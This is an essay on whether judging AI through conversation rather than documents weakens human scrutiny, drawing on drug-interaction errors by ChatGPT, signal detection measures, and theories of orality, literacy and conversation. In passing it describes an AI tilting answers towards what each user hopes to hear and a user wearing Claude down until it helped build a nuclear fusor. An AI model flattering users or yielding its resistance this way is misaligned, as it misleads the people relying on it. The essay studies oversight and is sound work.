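# Whether judging AI by talking to it, rather than by reading documents, weakens human scrutiny

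## What changes when a document becomes a conversation, and how scrutiny is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive. People now ask these assistants about medicine, law and politics, where they might once have read a leaflet or an article, and they also judge the AI itself by talking to it. A document is the same for every reader, and anyone can reread, search and compare it, whereas in a conversation what the AI says next depends on what the person has just said. The question is whether this change weakens scrutiny, which means testing a claim or a system. Scrutiny can be measured by whether people catch errors, resist weak arguments and check sources.

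Drug interactions are a useful case because a right answer exists and a wrong one can hurt somebody. In 2023, pharmacy researchers at Long Island University asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the COVID-19 antiviral Paxlovid together with verapamil, a blood pressure drug. ChatGPT predicted no ill effects, Deseret News (2023) reported, although the medical literature already included cases of harm. Sara Grossman, a co-author of the study, explained in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a press release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), that the two drugs together may lower blood pressure too far. Later versions of ChatGPT are far more capable, but *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) still describes the reliability of such models in safety-critical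 settings as unclear.

A patient who takes verapamil and has just caught COVID-19 might read a one-page report by an AI on verapamil and a COVID-19 drug, or she might ask the AI about them in a chat. Either way, she has to decide whether the AI's account is right.

### Six differences

At least six things change between the report and the chat.

- She reads the report, but she may hear the chat, if she uses a voice assistant. This is a difference of modality, the channel of the message. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, a study of how people make sure they have understood each other, judged listening generally easier than reading, except perhaps for complicated instructions and abstract arguments. Drug advice can be both.
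- The report stays where it is. "Speech fades quickly", as Clark and Brennan put it, and they gave the name reviewability to the chance of going back over a message. A typed chat lies closer to the report, since the log remains on the screen, though a dose from twenty turns ago may take some finding.
- The report's author decided what comes first and what to leave out. In the chat the patient has interactivity: she can ask, object and steer. She can demand a source, for instance. She can also fail to ask the one question that matters, which a good report would have answered anyway.
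- The chat adapts to her. If she mentions her age, her dose or her fear of hospitals, the next answer may change. The next patient gets other words, so no pharmacist can check the text in advance on behalf of everyone.
- A chat can produce social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. Few people feel that a leaflet would mind their doubting it.
- The amount of content differs. A page holds perhaps 400 words. Fifteen minutes of chat may run to several thousand, or the patient may leave after two sentences.

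These differences often occur together, but they don't have to. Brennan, Kuhlen and Charoy, in *Discourse and Dialogue*, point out that people hold dialogues in speech, over the telephone and by email, and that a monologue can be spoken or written. A podcast is spoken but gives listeners no chance to reply, while a typed chat allows replies without speech. A page of speech bubbles that nobody can answer has only the visual format of a chat.

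Suppose a hospital gives half its patients the report, lets the other half talk to a voice assistant, and finds more mistakes in the second group. The cause could be the voice, the lack of a page to go back to, the assistant's friendly manner, or the larger number of statements to check, and the result fits all four. Eveland (2003), in *A “Mix of Attributes” Approach to the Study of Media Effects*, saw similar limits in the traditional way of studying news media, and proposed treating each medium as a mix of attributes whose effects researchers could study in their own right.

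An experiment that crossed all six differences, with two settings for each, would need 64 groups of participants, and several of the combinations would make no sense. Researchers therefore vary one or two things and hold the rest constant. They may lay out identical words as an article and as a chat, or print an answer for one group and play it aloud to another. They may also give the transcript of one patient's chat to a second patient, who can only read it. This design keeps the words and length the same but still changes two things at once, because the second patient cannot ask questions and is reading a text that was adapted to somebody else.

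The hospital's crude comparison is still useful. If the hospital is choosing between this leaflet and this assistant, it needs to know the total effect. But the result may not apply to an assistant that types instead of speaking, or that gives shorter answers.

### Judging the claim and judging the AI

The patient may be judging either the claim that these two drugs are safe together or the AI that made it. Judging the AI means asking whether it is competent on drug interactions, whether it says when it is unsure because it lacks information, and whether it skews its answers towards what a worried person hopes to hear.

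*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two ways that people guard against misinformation from other people. They examine the content to decide what to believe, and the source to decide who to believe. A reliable source must be competent, meaning it has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share that information. The second condition doesn't fit an AI neatly. The nearest equivalent is probably whether the system's training and instructions steer its output towards the truth or towards something else, such as the user's approval or a sale.

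Judging the claim and judging the AI affect each other. A patient who cannot assess the pharmacology falls back on her opinion of the AI, and an answer she knows to be wrong lowers that opinion. But the two judgements need different evidence. She can check the claim in a drug reference, regardless of how the chat went. Judging the AI's competence takes more than one correct answer, because competence varies with the topic. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, a medical paper from 2026, describes preliminary research in which ChatGPT often recognised basic drug interactions but was less reliable across clinical settings, drug classes and complex cases. Sperber and colleagues note that adjusting trust to the topic and circumstances takes effort, so people commonly rely on a general impression of the source.

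The chat is also evidence about the AI, because it is a sample of the system's behaviour. The sample is small, and the patient selected it through her own questions. A document about the AI, such as a record of its errors over ten thousand questions, gives her a much larger sample but no feel for the system. So if an experiment found that conversation made people worse at checking claims, that would not show that it made them worse at judging the AI, or vice versa.

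### Discernment and response bias

To test whether scrutiny weakened, researchers need claims whose truth they already know. They show people a mix of true and false claims and record which ones each person accepts. Counting only the false claims accepted does not distinguish someone who accepts everything from someone who tries hard but cannot tell true from false.

Signal detection theory separates discernment from response bias. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. When the theory is applied to claims, each claim seems more or less plausible to a person, and she accepts it if its plausibility passes a threshold. True claims seem more plausible on average than false ones, but plausibility varies within each group, giving two overlapping bell curves. Discernment is the distance between the curves. Response bias is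 her general readiness to accept or reject claims regardless of their truth, represented by where she sets the threshold.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two proportions are enough to locate them: H, the share of true claims that she accepts, and F, the share of false claims that she accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in units of standard deviation: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. The two measures are then

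d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first formula follows from the picture. The false claims are centred at 0 and the true claims at d′, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at k. The share of false claims above the threshold gives z(F) = −k, and the share of true claims above it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves d′. The second formula gives k − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two centres. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell true claims from false ones. A c of 0 means that she leans neither way, and a negative c means that she leans towards accepting.

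In this invented example, one group judges an AI's claims about drugs from a document, and two other groups each judge them in a different kind of conversation. In the last column, half of the claims are assumed to be true.

| Format | True claims accepted (H) | False claims accepted (F) | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Conversation A | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 | 67.5% |
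| Conversation B | 90% | 46.5% | 1.37 | −0.60 | about 72% |

For the document, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.37. People in Conversation A accepted a few more of the true claims and many more of the false ones. Their d′ fell to 1.04, so they were both more trusting and worse at telling true claims from false ones. People in Conversation B also accepted far more false claims than readers of the document did, but their d′ was the same as the readers'. They could tell true from false just as well and were only more willing to accept claims.

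Simpler scores would have hidden this. In Conversation B the share of correct verdicts drops by about three points, and the gap between H and F shrinks from 50 points to 43.5, so discernment would seem to have suffered by either score. Stanislaw and Todorov list both among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke object on similar grounds to the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items, a common score in misinformation research.

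The distinction has already changed conclusions in that field. Several teams had reported that online games could teach players to resist fake news. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed the data with signal detection methods and found no such improvement. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, then found that discernment improved once they added feedback exercises. Discernment can also change without a change in bias. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people who read news headlines under time pressure scored 1.17 on discrimination, compared with 1.44 for unhurried readers, but their general readiness to call a headline true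 did not change.

Whether the higher trust in Conversation B is bad depends on what the AI gets wrong and how often. If 950 of every 1,000 claims are true, readers of the document wrongly reject 190 true claims and accept 15 false ones, for a total of 205 mistakes. People in Conversation B reject 95 true claims and accept about 23 false ones, for a total of 118. A low threshold for accepting claims suits a reliable source, and *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) connects people's generally low threshold with the fact that most of the information they meet is true. If half of the claims are false, the document leads to fewer mistakes, 250 compared with about 283 for Conversation B. The harm each mistake does also matters. If the patient doubts a true reassurance, she has to call the pharmacist, but if she believes a false one, she may faint on the stairs.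 Even when 95% of the claims are true, the document is better if believing a falsehood does more than about twelve times as much harm as doubting a truth.

The two failings also need different remedies. A banner warning that the AI makes mistakes may raise everyone's threshold without helping anyone find the mistakes. That could be enough for Conversation B, but it wouldn't restore the discernment lost in Conversation A, where people need better evidence or better ways to check it.

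Both formulas rest on assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is unaffected by the threshold only if the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and that this cannot be tested with yes-or-no verdicts. It can be tested with graded answers, such as a scale from 1 for "certainly false" to 6 for "certainly true". If a study has only yes-or-no verdicts and the threshold moved a lot, a small change in d′ deserves some suspicion. Small samples also make d′ noisy. If a person judges 20 true claims and accepts 16, accepting one more raises d′ by about 0.2, more than half the gap between the document and Conversation A.

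The same measures apply to people whose job is to check AI systems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to spotting inaccurate and unfair outputs. Treating errors rather than truths as the signal leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. The method also works for some judgements of the AI itself. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses both measures to assess how well interrogators tell an AI's responses from a human's. Judgements of an AI's character are harder to assess because researchers seldom have correct answers to score them against. When people must act on an AI's advice, many studies count how often they follow it when it is wrong. This measure, called overreliance, does not by itself separate poor discernment from high trust.

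### Persuasion and loss of scrutiny

Much of the evidence on conversation comes from experiments that measure how far people's opinions move, not how well they scrutinise what they are told. An AI that shifts opinions further in conversation than a written message does has persuaded more, but it has not necessarily weakened scrutiny. Suppose the patient starts out convinced that her two drugs are harmless together. The AI tells her about the danger to her blood pressure, answers her objections and points her to a reference, which she looks up. She changes her mind completely, having scrutinised the claim well. If she had brushed the warning aside, a persuasion score would have recorded strong resistance, even though she had scrutinised the claim less.

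The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments, from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding, but it notes that researchers disagree about where the line falls. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses on the process: legitimate persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. A ten-point shift on an opinion scale doesn't show which of the two caused it.

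An older method measures scrutiny more directly by varying the quality of the arguments. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with either strong or weak arguments for a product, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Students with a stake in the product responded more to argument quality, and those without one responded more to who was endorsing it. The gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments indicates how much people scrutinize them. People would still be weighing what they heard if conversation made both kinds more persuasive by the same amount, but not if it made weak arguments as persuasive as strong ones.

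This method is partly circular because Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments into strong and weak by the thoughts they provoked in test readers. People who respond to "strong" arguments may only be responding to what people like them find convincing. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) addresses this problem by comparing Petty and Cacioppo's materials with independent standards of good argument. Using claims known to be true or false avoids the problem, but excludes most political and moral questions, which have no established answers.

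*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tentatively attributes the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers in a conversation, and suggests that this could leave citizens better informed. That is possible if the information is accurate and not too one-sided. But a person who meets forty factual claims in ten minutes cannot look up many of them, and even if all of them are true, they can still mislead her if they were chosen from one side of a question.

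## Theories of speech and writing, from Plato to Walter Ong

The worry that a new medium might make people worse at judging what they learn is about 2,400 years old and was first famously raised about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, which Harold Fowler translated in 1914, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who presents his invention of letters to King Thamus. Thamus objects that people will trust marks outside themselves and stop exercising their memories, and that because they will read many things without a teacher, they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little.

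Socrates' next complaint bears more directly on scrutiny. He says written words are like the figures in a painting: they look alive, but if anyone questions them they "always say only one and the same thing". Writers also can't choose who reads a text, and they have to defend it themselves when someone attacks it unfairly. Socrates prefers the living speech of someone who knows the subject, can answer for it and can tell whom to address. If the verapamil patient's one-page report warns of low blood pressure but leaves out how long the danger lasts, she can't find out by rereading it, but she can ask in the chat.

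Plato's objection to writing is mainly that readers can't question it. He extends the objection to the rhapsodes, who recited poetry to audiences "without opportunity for questioning and teaching". A podcast by an AI would fail his test for the same reason, even though it is spoken. A typed chat would pass half of it, because the person can ask questions. But Plato's living word belongs to someone who knows the subject, and a chatbot will usually produce an answer whether or not the system has anything reliable to base it on.

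### Words that stay still

In the early 1960s, several scholars reversed the complaint against writing. The classicist Eric Havelock argued in *Preface to Plato* (1963) that the spread of the alphabet in Greece had changed how people remembered and thought, and that Plato's analytic philosophy, including his attack on writing, depended on that change. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt proposed a mechanism in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963). They argued that people in a society without writing hand down what they know through a long chain of conversations, and that each generation adjusts this knowledge to present needs without noticing.

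Their best example comes from Nigeria, where British administrators wrote down the genealogies that the Tiv people cited in court cases. Forty years later, the Tiv said the written lists were wrong. Births, deaths and migrations had changed people's obligations to one another, and the spoken genealogies had changed to match. In northern Ghana, the Gonja said their state was divided into territories because its founder had made each of his seven sons ruler of one. Two of the territories later ceased to exist, and when researchers recorded the story again, sixty years after the first recording, it gave the founder five sons.

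Nobody in these stories lied; people had no earlier version to compare with the current one. Once the Greeks had the poems of Homer and Hesiod in writing, they could compare one account with another, and around 500 BC the historian Hecataeus called the stories of the Greeks many and "in my opinion ridiculous". Goody and Watt describe criticism as "the articulation of inconsistency". They hold that criticism is less likely in face-to-face talk, and that when it does happen, people more easily smooth it over or forget it.

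Goody returned to the point in a 1977 book, excerpted online as *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*. He argued that writing let people "scrutinise discourse in a different kind of way" by laying the words out before their eyes. But he thought writing had also encouraged "the orthodoxy of the book", roughly the opposite of scrutiny.

### Ong's portrait of oral thought

Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and literary scholar, drew this work together in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), now the most quoted book in the field. Its main subject is primary orality, the speech and thought of people who have never encountered writing. Ong argues that such people know only what they can recall, so they have to think in forms that are easy to recall. He derives nine features of their speech and thought from this, and six of them matter here.

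| Feature | What Ong means | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Speakers join statements with "and" instead of ranking them by "when", "because" or "although" | The opening of Genesis has nine introductory "ands" in a Bible of 1610 and two in one of 1970 |
| Aggregative | Words travel in fixed clusters that nobody takes apart | Soldiers are always brave, oaks always sturdy |
| Redundant | Speakers repeat themselves, because listeners cannot look back | African drum messages need about eight times as many words as speech |
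| Agonistic | Knowledge comes in the form of a contest | One proverb challenges the hearer to top it with another |
| Participatory | To know something is to identify closely with it | A performer of the Mwindo epic of the Nyanga, in central Africa, slips into "I" when he tells the hero's deeds |
| Situational | Concepts stay close to practical life | People call a drawn circle a plate or a moon |

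Several of these features would blunt criticism. A listener who is trying to keep up has little chance to analyze a claim, and Ong calls analysis without writing "a high-risk procedure", since there is nowhere to record the parts. Speakers also tend to gloss over discrepancies, because repeated corrections make them sound unconvincing. A writer can delete a mistake without readers knowing, which improves the text but doesn't necessarily help them. When an AI takes back its first answer in a chat, the log gives readers a useful warning that a polished report would have hidden.

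Ong also describes oral cultures as agonistic, which suggests that speech can encourage scrutiny. People in these cultures often challenge what they hear, and someone who expects to answer a proverb with a better one is hardly a passive listener. An AI assistant that agrees with its user and praises her questions would let her take part in the exchange, as oral cultures do, but without the verbal combat.

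Ong agrees with Plato that texts can't respond, and adds that there is "no way directly to refute a text", because the same words are still on the page after the most devastating refutation. He thinks this partly explains why "the book says" so often passes for "it is true". But fixed wording also helps anyone whose job is to check it. An error in a drug leaflet stays there until a pharmacist finds it, and her correction then serves every later reader. A patient chatting with an AI may well get it to back down, but that correction doesn't carry over to the next patient's chat.

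Ong's other influential idea is secondary orality, his name for the spoken culture of telephone, radio and television. It resembles the older oral culture in its group feeling, its attention to the present and its use of formulas, but it depends on writing and print and is much more deliberate. In their 1858 debates, Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas each spoke outdoors for an hour and a half, in front of as many as 15,000 people. In a televised debate, as Ong describes it, the candidates make short presentations to an audience they can't see or hear.

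Ong put computers on the side of writing, though people who call chatbots "oral" tend to cite him. In 1982 he called computers passive, as Plato had called texts. In *Orality-Literacy Studies and the Unity of the Human Race* (1987), he described the computer as extending the analysis that writing had begun, and conceded that nobody yet had adequate terms for how speech and writing mix in electronic media. According to the critic Megan Marz in *The Return to Orality*, Ong said in a 1996 interview that online text reaches people through the eye and so is "not directly oral at all". He suggested calling it "secondary literacy".

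### From Ong to the chatbot

Ong never had to deal with a text that answers back. The argument that others can build from his work goes roughly like this:

1. A fixed text lets readers compare statements, both within the text and with other texts.
2. Comparison makes criticism possible.
3. A chat takes the fixity away.
4. Therefore a chat weakens criticism.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. If comparison is only one way to criticise a claim, losing it need not matter to people who have another. A chat lets them ask questions, which is the method Plato preferred. The argument must also show that questioning cannot make up for what people lose, and Ong offers little evidence on that.

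It is hard to dispute that fixed text allows comparison. The British officials needed their lists to notice that the spoken genealogies differed, though they took the mismatch for a mistake by the Tiv. But a good document offers more than fixed text. Ong gives much of the credit to lists, charts and indexes, and a log of twenty conversational turns has none of these. A patient comparing two doses will find them faster in a table than in a log that contains the same numbers.

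The claim that comparison leads to criticism is weaker. Comparison exposes contradictions, but a leaflet can be consistent and still wrong. When two versions conflict, comparison alone doesn't show which is right. The Tiv and the officials, for example, had both versions in front of them and drew opposite conclusions. Goody and Watt call their generalisations about Greece "extremely tentative and hypothetical". They also note that Egypt, Babylon and China had writing but apparently no such thorough challenge to tradition, perhaps because reading there was more confined to priests and administrators. So writing may help people who already have some reason to criticise, and the freedom to do so, without giving them either.

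A typed chat with an AI leaves a log, so it keeps the fixity of writing. The user can go back over earlier statements, which is the advantage of writing that Ong and Goody stressed most and called "backward scanning". A spoken answer lacks this fixity unless the app keeps a transcript, and even then the user has to stop listening to read it.

People who chat with an AI, whether by typing or speaking, don't all receive the same text, as readers of a document do. Ong describes West African griots who recite genealogies from memory and drop those that nobody asks for any more. A griot who works for a princely family adjusts the recital to flatter his employers. An AI that tilts its answers towards what each user hopes to hear does something similar, and each user sees only her own version. But users can learn from these differences if they compare their chats. If two patients asked about the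 same drugs at the same doses, and found that the AI had told one that the combination was safe and the other that it was dangerous, they would learn something about the AI's reliability that they couldn't learn by comparing two copies of the same leaflet.

### Bears in the snow

Ong also made the larger claim that writing had changed the mind itself, so that literate people think differently even when they have no page in front of them. If that were true, a society that replaced reading with chatting might gradually lose the habit of criticism, even if it kept logs of its chats.

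His richest evidence comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who did fieldwork in remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in 1931 and 1932, as collective farming was beginning there. Luria and his colleagues had long conversations with villagers in tea houses and slipped in their test questions as if they were riddles. One question went roughly like this. In the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white. Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. What colour are the bears there? A typical villager answered that he didn't know. He had seen a black bear and never any others, and each place had its own animals. When a barely literate chairman of a collective farm heard the problem a second time, he replied, "To go by your words, they should all be white."

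In another task, people looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and had to say which belonged together. Villagers who couldn't read refused to leave out the log because, they said, tools are no use without wood. An 18-year-old with two years of village school sorted a similar set by category and defended his answer when the interviewer challenged it.

Ong concludes only that the villagers would not fit their thinking into formal syllogisms, not that they were illogical, and he puts this down to their lack of literacy. But the interviews cannot separate the effect of literacy from the effects of schooling and work, because some of the people who could read had also been to school, and others had jobs on the new collective farms. Luria worked within a Marxist framework that gave weight to economic change, and Ong admits that Luria did not systematically sort his findings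 by literacy. The anthropologist James Fernandez, whom Ong cites, offered a plainer explanation. Syllogisms have a special rule, that the answer must follow from the premises alone, and people without academic schooling have had no occasion to learn it.

Using these interviews as evidence about scrutiny has another problem. The man who had only ever seen a black bear did poorly at deduction, but he seems to have done rather well at resisting a stranger's unsupported claim about a place he had never visited.

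### Reading without school

Before Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia, research on the effects of writing had mostly compared children who went to school with children who didn't, and credited writing with the difference. To separate the effects of reading from those of school, researchers need people who have learned to read without going to school. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years before the study. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read it, and they learned it without schools or professional teachers.

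Scribner and Cole (1978) gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults for *Literacy without Schooling*. People with more years of school did better on sorting and verbal reasoning, the tasks psychologists had thought most sensitive to literacy, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better on them than people who couldn't read at all.

Literacy did have narrow effects. Readers of the script were slightly better at explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. They were far better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, probably because they wrote letters to people in other towns and had learned to say at the start what a message was about. The script has no spaces between words, so readers have to puzzle out strings of syllables, and advanced readers were better than everyone else at understanding recorded speech that had pauses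 between syllables. The advantage disappeared when the pauses came between whole words. On every task, some people who couldn't read scored high.

Even the effect of schooling was less consistent than this suggests. *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (Spinuzzi, 2018) reports that, in Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, living in a town was the only factor consistently linked with sorting objects by category. Cole and Sharp likewise report that schooling makes little difference to test results for some tasks and some groups.

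This counts against the idea that reading produces a generally critical mind, which chatting might then undo. But the Vai used their script for letters, business ledgers and lists of funeral gifts. Scribner and Cole accept that literacy might have broader effects in a society with more varied uses of writing, and they suggest that analysing a text critically could train analysis where memorising it would not. They also compared people who could read with people who couldn't, so they did not test Ong's more modest point that a person checks a claim better with the page in front of her than without it. That point matters most for somebody choosing between a report and a voice assistant.

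Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, also object to using cultural history as evidence about individuals. A way of reasoning may have needed writing to first appear, but people don't necessarily have to write to learn it, because a teacher can pass it on in conversation. Ong himself allowed that the feel for precision that writing creates "can feed back into speech, and does". An experienced reader may therefore bring her habits of checking to a chat with an AI.

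### The "Great Divide" and its revival

Critics use the name "Great Divide" for the view that literacy separates two kinds of mind. In *Oral Residue*, the media scholar Mack Hagood calls it a zombie idea that journalists keep reviving, and lists scholars who have attacked it over five decades, including Scribner, Ruth Finnegan and Brian Street. His essay mostly names these critics and leaves their main arguments for a later instalment. John Halverson made a more specific attack in *Olson on literacy* (online 2009). He examined the psychologist David Olson's proposals that literacy had taught people to write explicit prose and to tell data from interpretation, and judged that the proposals lacked the evidence to show that literacy had any significant effect on thinking. In a paper based on a 2008 seminar, Olson described the literacy hypothesis as a "bold claim".

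Ong's writing supports the charge only in part. He wrote that even moderate literacy makes "a tremendous difference in thought processes". But he also wrote at length about the "oral residue" in literate societies, and in 1987 he insisted that oral peoples can have high intelligence and that the ages of speech, writing, print and electronics form a continuum as well as a series of breaks. Popular writers tend to pick up claims like the first rather than these qualifications.

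Some of those writers now write about AI. Squishy Computer's *LLMs and hyper-orality* goes through Ong's features and concludes that language models turn written knowledge back into a kind of speech. The technology writer Jasmine Sun (2025), in *Talk Is Cheap*, sees chatbots as part of a revival of oral culture. She argues that writing let people consider an idea apart from its author, whereas a chatbot builds authority through a relationship, as a village elder might. This is a plausible claim about scrutiny, but in her main example a person wears down the AI's resistance. A 20-year-old engineer spent many hours feeding Claude emails, parts lists and diagrams until it helped him build a nuclear fusor.

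The journalist Derek Thompson drew the opposite conclusion from the same theory. In a podcast quoted by Hagood, he suggested that social media might be the revenge of orality but that an age of AI would be more like "the revenge of literacy". If the theory can classify chatbots as either oral or literate, calling them oral explains very little unless we specify which property of speech they are supposed to share.

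Marz rejects the label outright. Chatbots simulate conversation, but the exchange is written, and she regards the prompt as a new type of writing. She also points out that technology companies have often replaced spoken exchanges, such as phoning for a taxi, with text. This complicates the comparison between chats and documents. A patient who types a question to an AI might otherwise have read a leaflet, but she might also have phoned the pharmacist, in which case the chat gives her more text to reread than the call would have.

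The philosopher David Gunkel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Does Writing have a Future?*. Because language models write without ever having spoken, he treats them as an unusually pure form of writing, with no author to vouch for the words. He welcomes this because it leaves interpretation to the reader. For someone trying to check a claim, though, the missing author is a problem for Plato's remedy, which was to have the author come and defend the text. When the patient challenges a chatbot's answer, she gets more text from the same system, which may contain a reason she can check or may only sound like a defence.

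### What the theories predict

These ideas can be tested as hypotheses about particular features of a chat. If scrutiny depends on the words staying available to reread, people in a typed chat with a full log should catch about as many contradictions as readers of a document, and people whose messages vanish after a few seconds should catch fewer. An experimenter could have the AI give one dose in the third turn and a different one in the twentieth, then count how many people notice. People using a voice assistant should catch about as few contradictions as those with vanishing messages, and an on-screen transcript should close most of the gap. Research on spoken and typed debates with an AI comes close to this comparison.

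Rereading helps people catch statements that contradict each other, but not a lone falsehood that fits everything around it. Listeners should therefore do much worse than readers at catching contradictions, but only slightly worse at catching isolated errors. If they fell equally far behind on both, the cause would be something other than being unable to go back over the words, perhaps the effort of following speech or the appeal of the voice.

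Ong described oral thought as participatory. If taking part in a conversation ties a claim to its speaker, people chatting with an AI should respond less to the quality of its arguments than readers do, and more to how much they like the AI, even when every word stays on the screen. Signal detection measures would show whether they had become worse at telling good arguments from bad or only readier to accept any argument. By the same reasoning, a combative assistant should keep people more alert than an agreeable one.

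Plato's complaint about writing implies the opposite of Ong's worry. People who can ask their own questions should judge better than people who only read the transcript of someone else's conversation, especially when the transcript leaves out a fact they need.

The claim about lasting changes to the mind would take months to test. Researchers could have some people learn about a series of topics by chatting and others by reading, then give everyone the same unfamiliar documents to check. On Ong's view, the people who chatted should become worse critics in general. On Scribner and Cole's view, they should get worse only at skills they had stopped practising, such as comparing two written sources, and might even get better at asking questions.

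## Theories of questioning: why talk might help or harm a judge

Plato assumed that people who can question a speaker will use the chance to test what he says, but people usually talk to get something done together rather than to test each other. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described what people take for granted when they cooperate in this way.

### Reading a reply as a full answer

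Grice starts from the cooperative principle, under which people expect each other to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. He divides this principle into more specific rules that he calls maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
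- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners use the maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond his words. In Grice's example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". A assumes that the remark is relevant and looks for a meaning that would make it so, such as that the friend might be dishonest. Grice called such an unstated meaning an implicature.

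A reply can therefore mislead without containing anything false. Suppose the patient types "Can I take Paxlovid with verapamil?" and the AI answers, correctly, that Paxlovid's common side effects include diarrhoea and an odd taste in the mouth. If she takes this as a relevant and sufficient answer, she will conclude that the two drugs are safe together. The same sentence in a leaflet wouldn't suggest this, because its writer didn't know what she would ask. Grice's account therefore predicts that people will overlook omissions more easily in a conversation, where each reply seems to be written for their question.

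Grice offered no experiments. He thought it a fact that people mostly follow the maxims, and he admitted that he couldn't yet show why doing so was rational. For a while he compared talk to two people mending a car, who share an immediate aim, fit their contributions together and don't just walk off. He dropped this as a general explanation because quarrels and letters don't fit it well. If the comparison holds for some kinds of talk and not others, a patient who treats the chat as a cross-examination may assume less than one who treats it as help. In conversation, A can also always ask B what he meant by "yet", a remedy the leaflet doesn't offer.

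### Believing until something goes wrong

The communication researcher Timothy Levine makes a broader claim, which he calls truth-default theory. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he says that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't even consider whether the other person is honest. He considers this sensible because nobody could check all the information they receive. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) extends the theory to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up.

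The default applies to leaflets as well as chats, so the theory predicts a difference between them only if one supplies more triggers than the other. Burgoon, Buller and Floyd argue in their 2001 experimental paper, *Does Participation Affect Deception Success*, that two-way talk removes triggers. The partners feel connected, which makes them more trusting. The liar can watch the listener's reactions and repair his story. A suspicious listener tends to show it, which warns the liar, and a helpful one may fill the gaps in his story. An AI can't see the patient's face, but it does receive her words. If she types "That can't be right, my doctor prescribed both", it can adjust its next answer to what she would like to hear.

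To test their argument, Burgoon and colleagues recruited 64 students, half of whom brought a friend while the rest met a stranger. One person in each pair answered questions such as "Tell about a mistake you made recently", truthfully on some topics and deceptively on others. Half of the speakers held a normal conversation with their partner, and the other half talked without interruption. The partners then rated how truthful each answer was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speakers' own.

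They report that partners in conversation were worse at detecting deception, but the evidence is thin. The two tests of this difference gave p-values of .077 and .093, both above the usual .05 threshold. Speakers in conversation also reported a smaller gap between their honest and deceptive answers, 6.05 points compared with 7.65 on the 11-point scale, so their lies may simply have been milder. And the experimenters had told the partners that their main goal was to keep the talk flowing smoothly, which is realistic for small talk but makes the study a poor test of how well people can detect lies when they are trying to.

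The results support part of the mechanism. Partners gave speakers in conversation higher marks for clear, complete and fluent answers, 5.26 compared with 4.80 on a seven-point scale. *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit* (2003) reports another experiment, in which people who took part in a conversation judged the speaker's performance more leniently than observers did. Follow-up questions don't necessarily correct this leniency. In deception research, pressing for more detail has sometimes shifted people's response bias, so that they judged everyone more truthful, liars included, without getting any better at telling who was lying.

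Levine's experiments suggest that the choice of question greatly affects how well people detect lies. On average, people are right about 54% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. In *Deception detection and question effects* (2023), he had 81 South Korean students judge English-language interviews with Americans. Their accuracy ranged from around 30% to 65%, depending on the type of question. If half the speakers were lying and the judges favoured neither answer, 54% would be a d′ of 0.20, 65% would be 0.77 and 30% would be −1.05. The negative figure means that the answers to the questions with 30% accuracy made liars look honest and honest people look like liars. Levine told Medical Xpress (2014) that "fairly minor changes in the questions can really improve accuracy".

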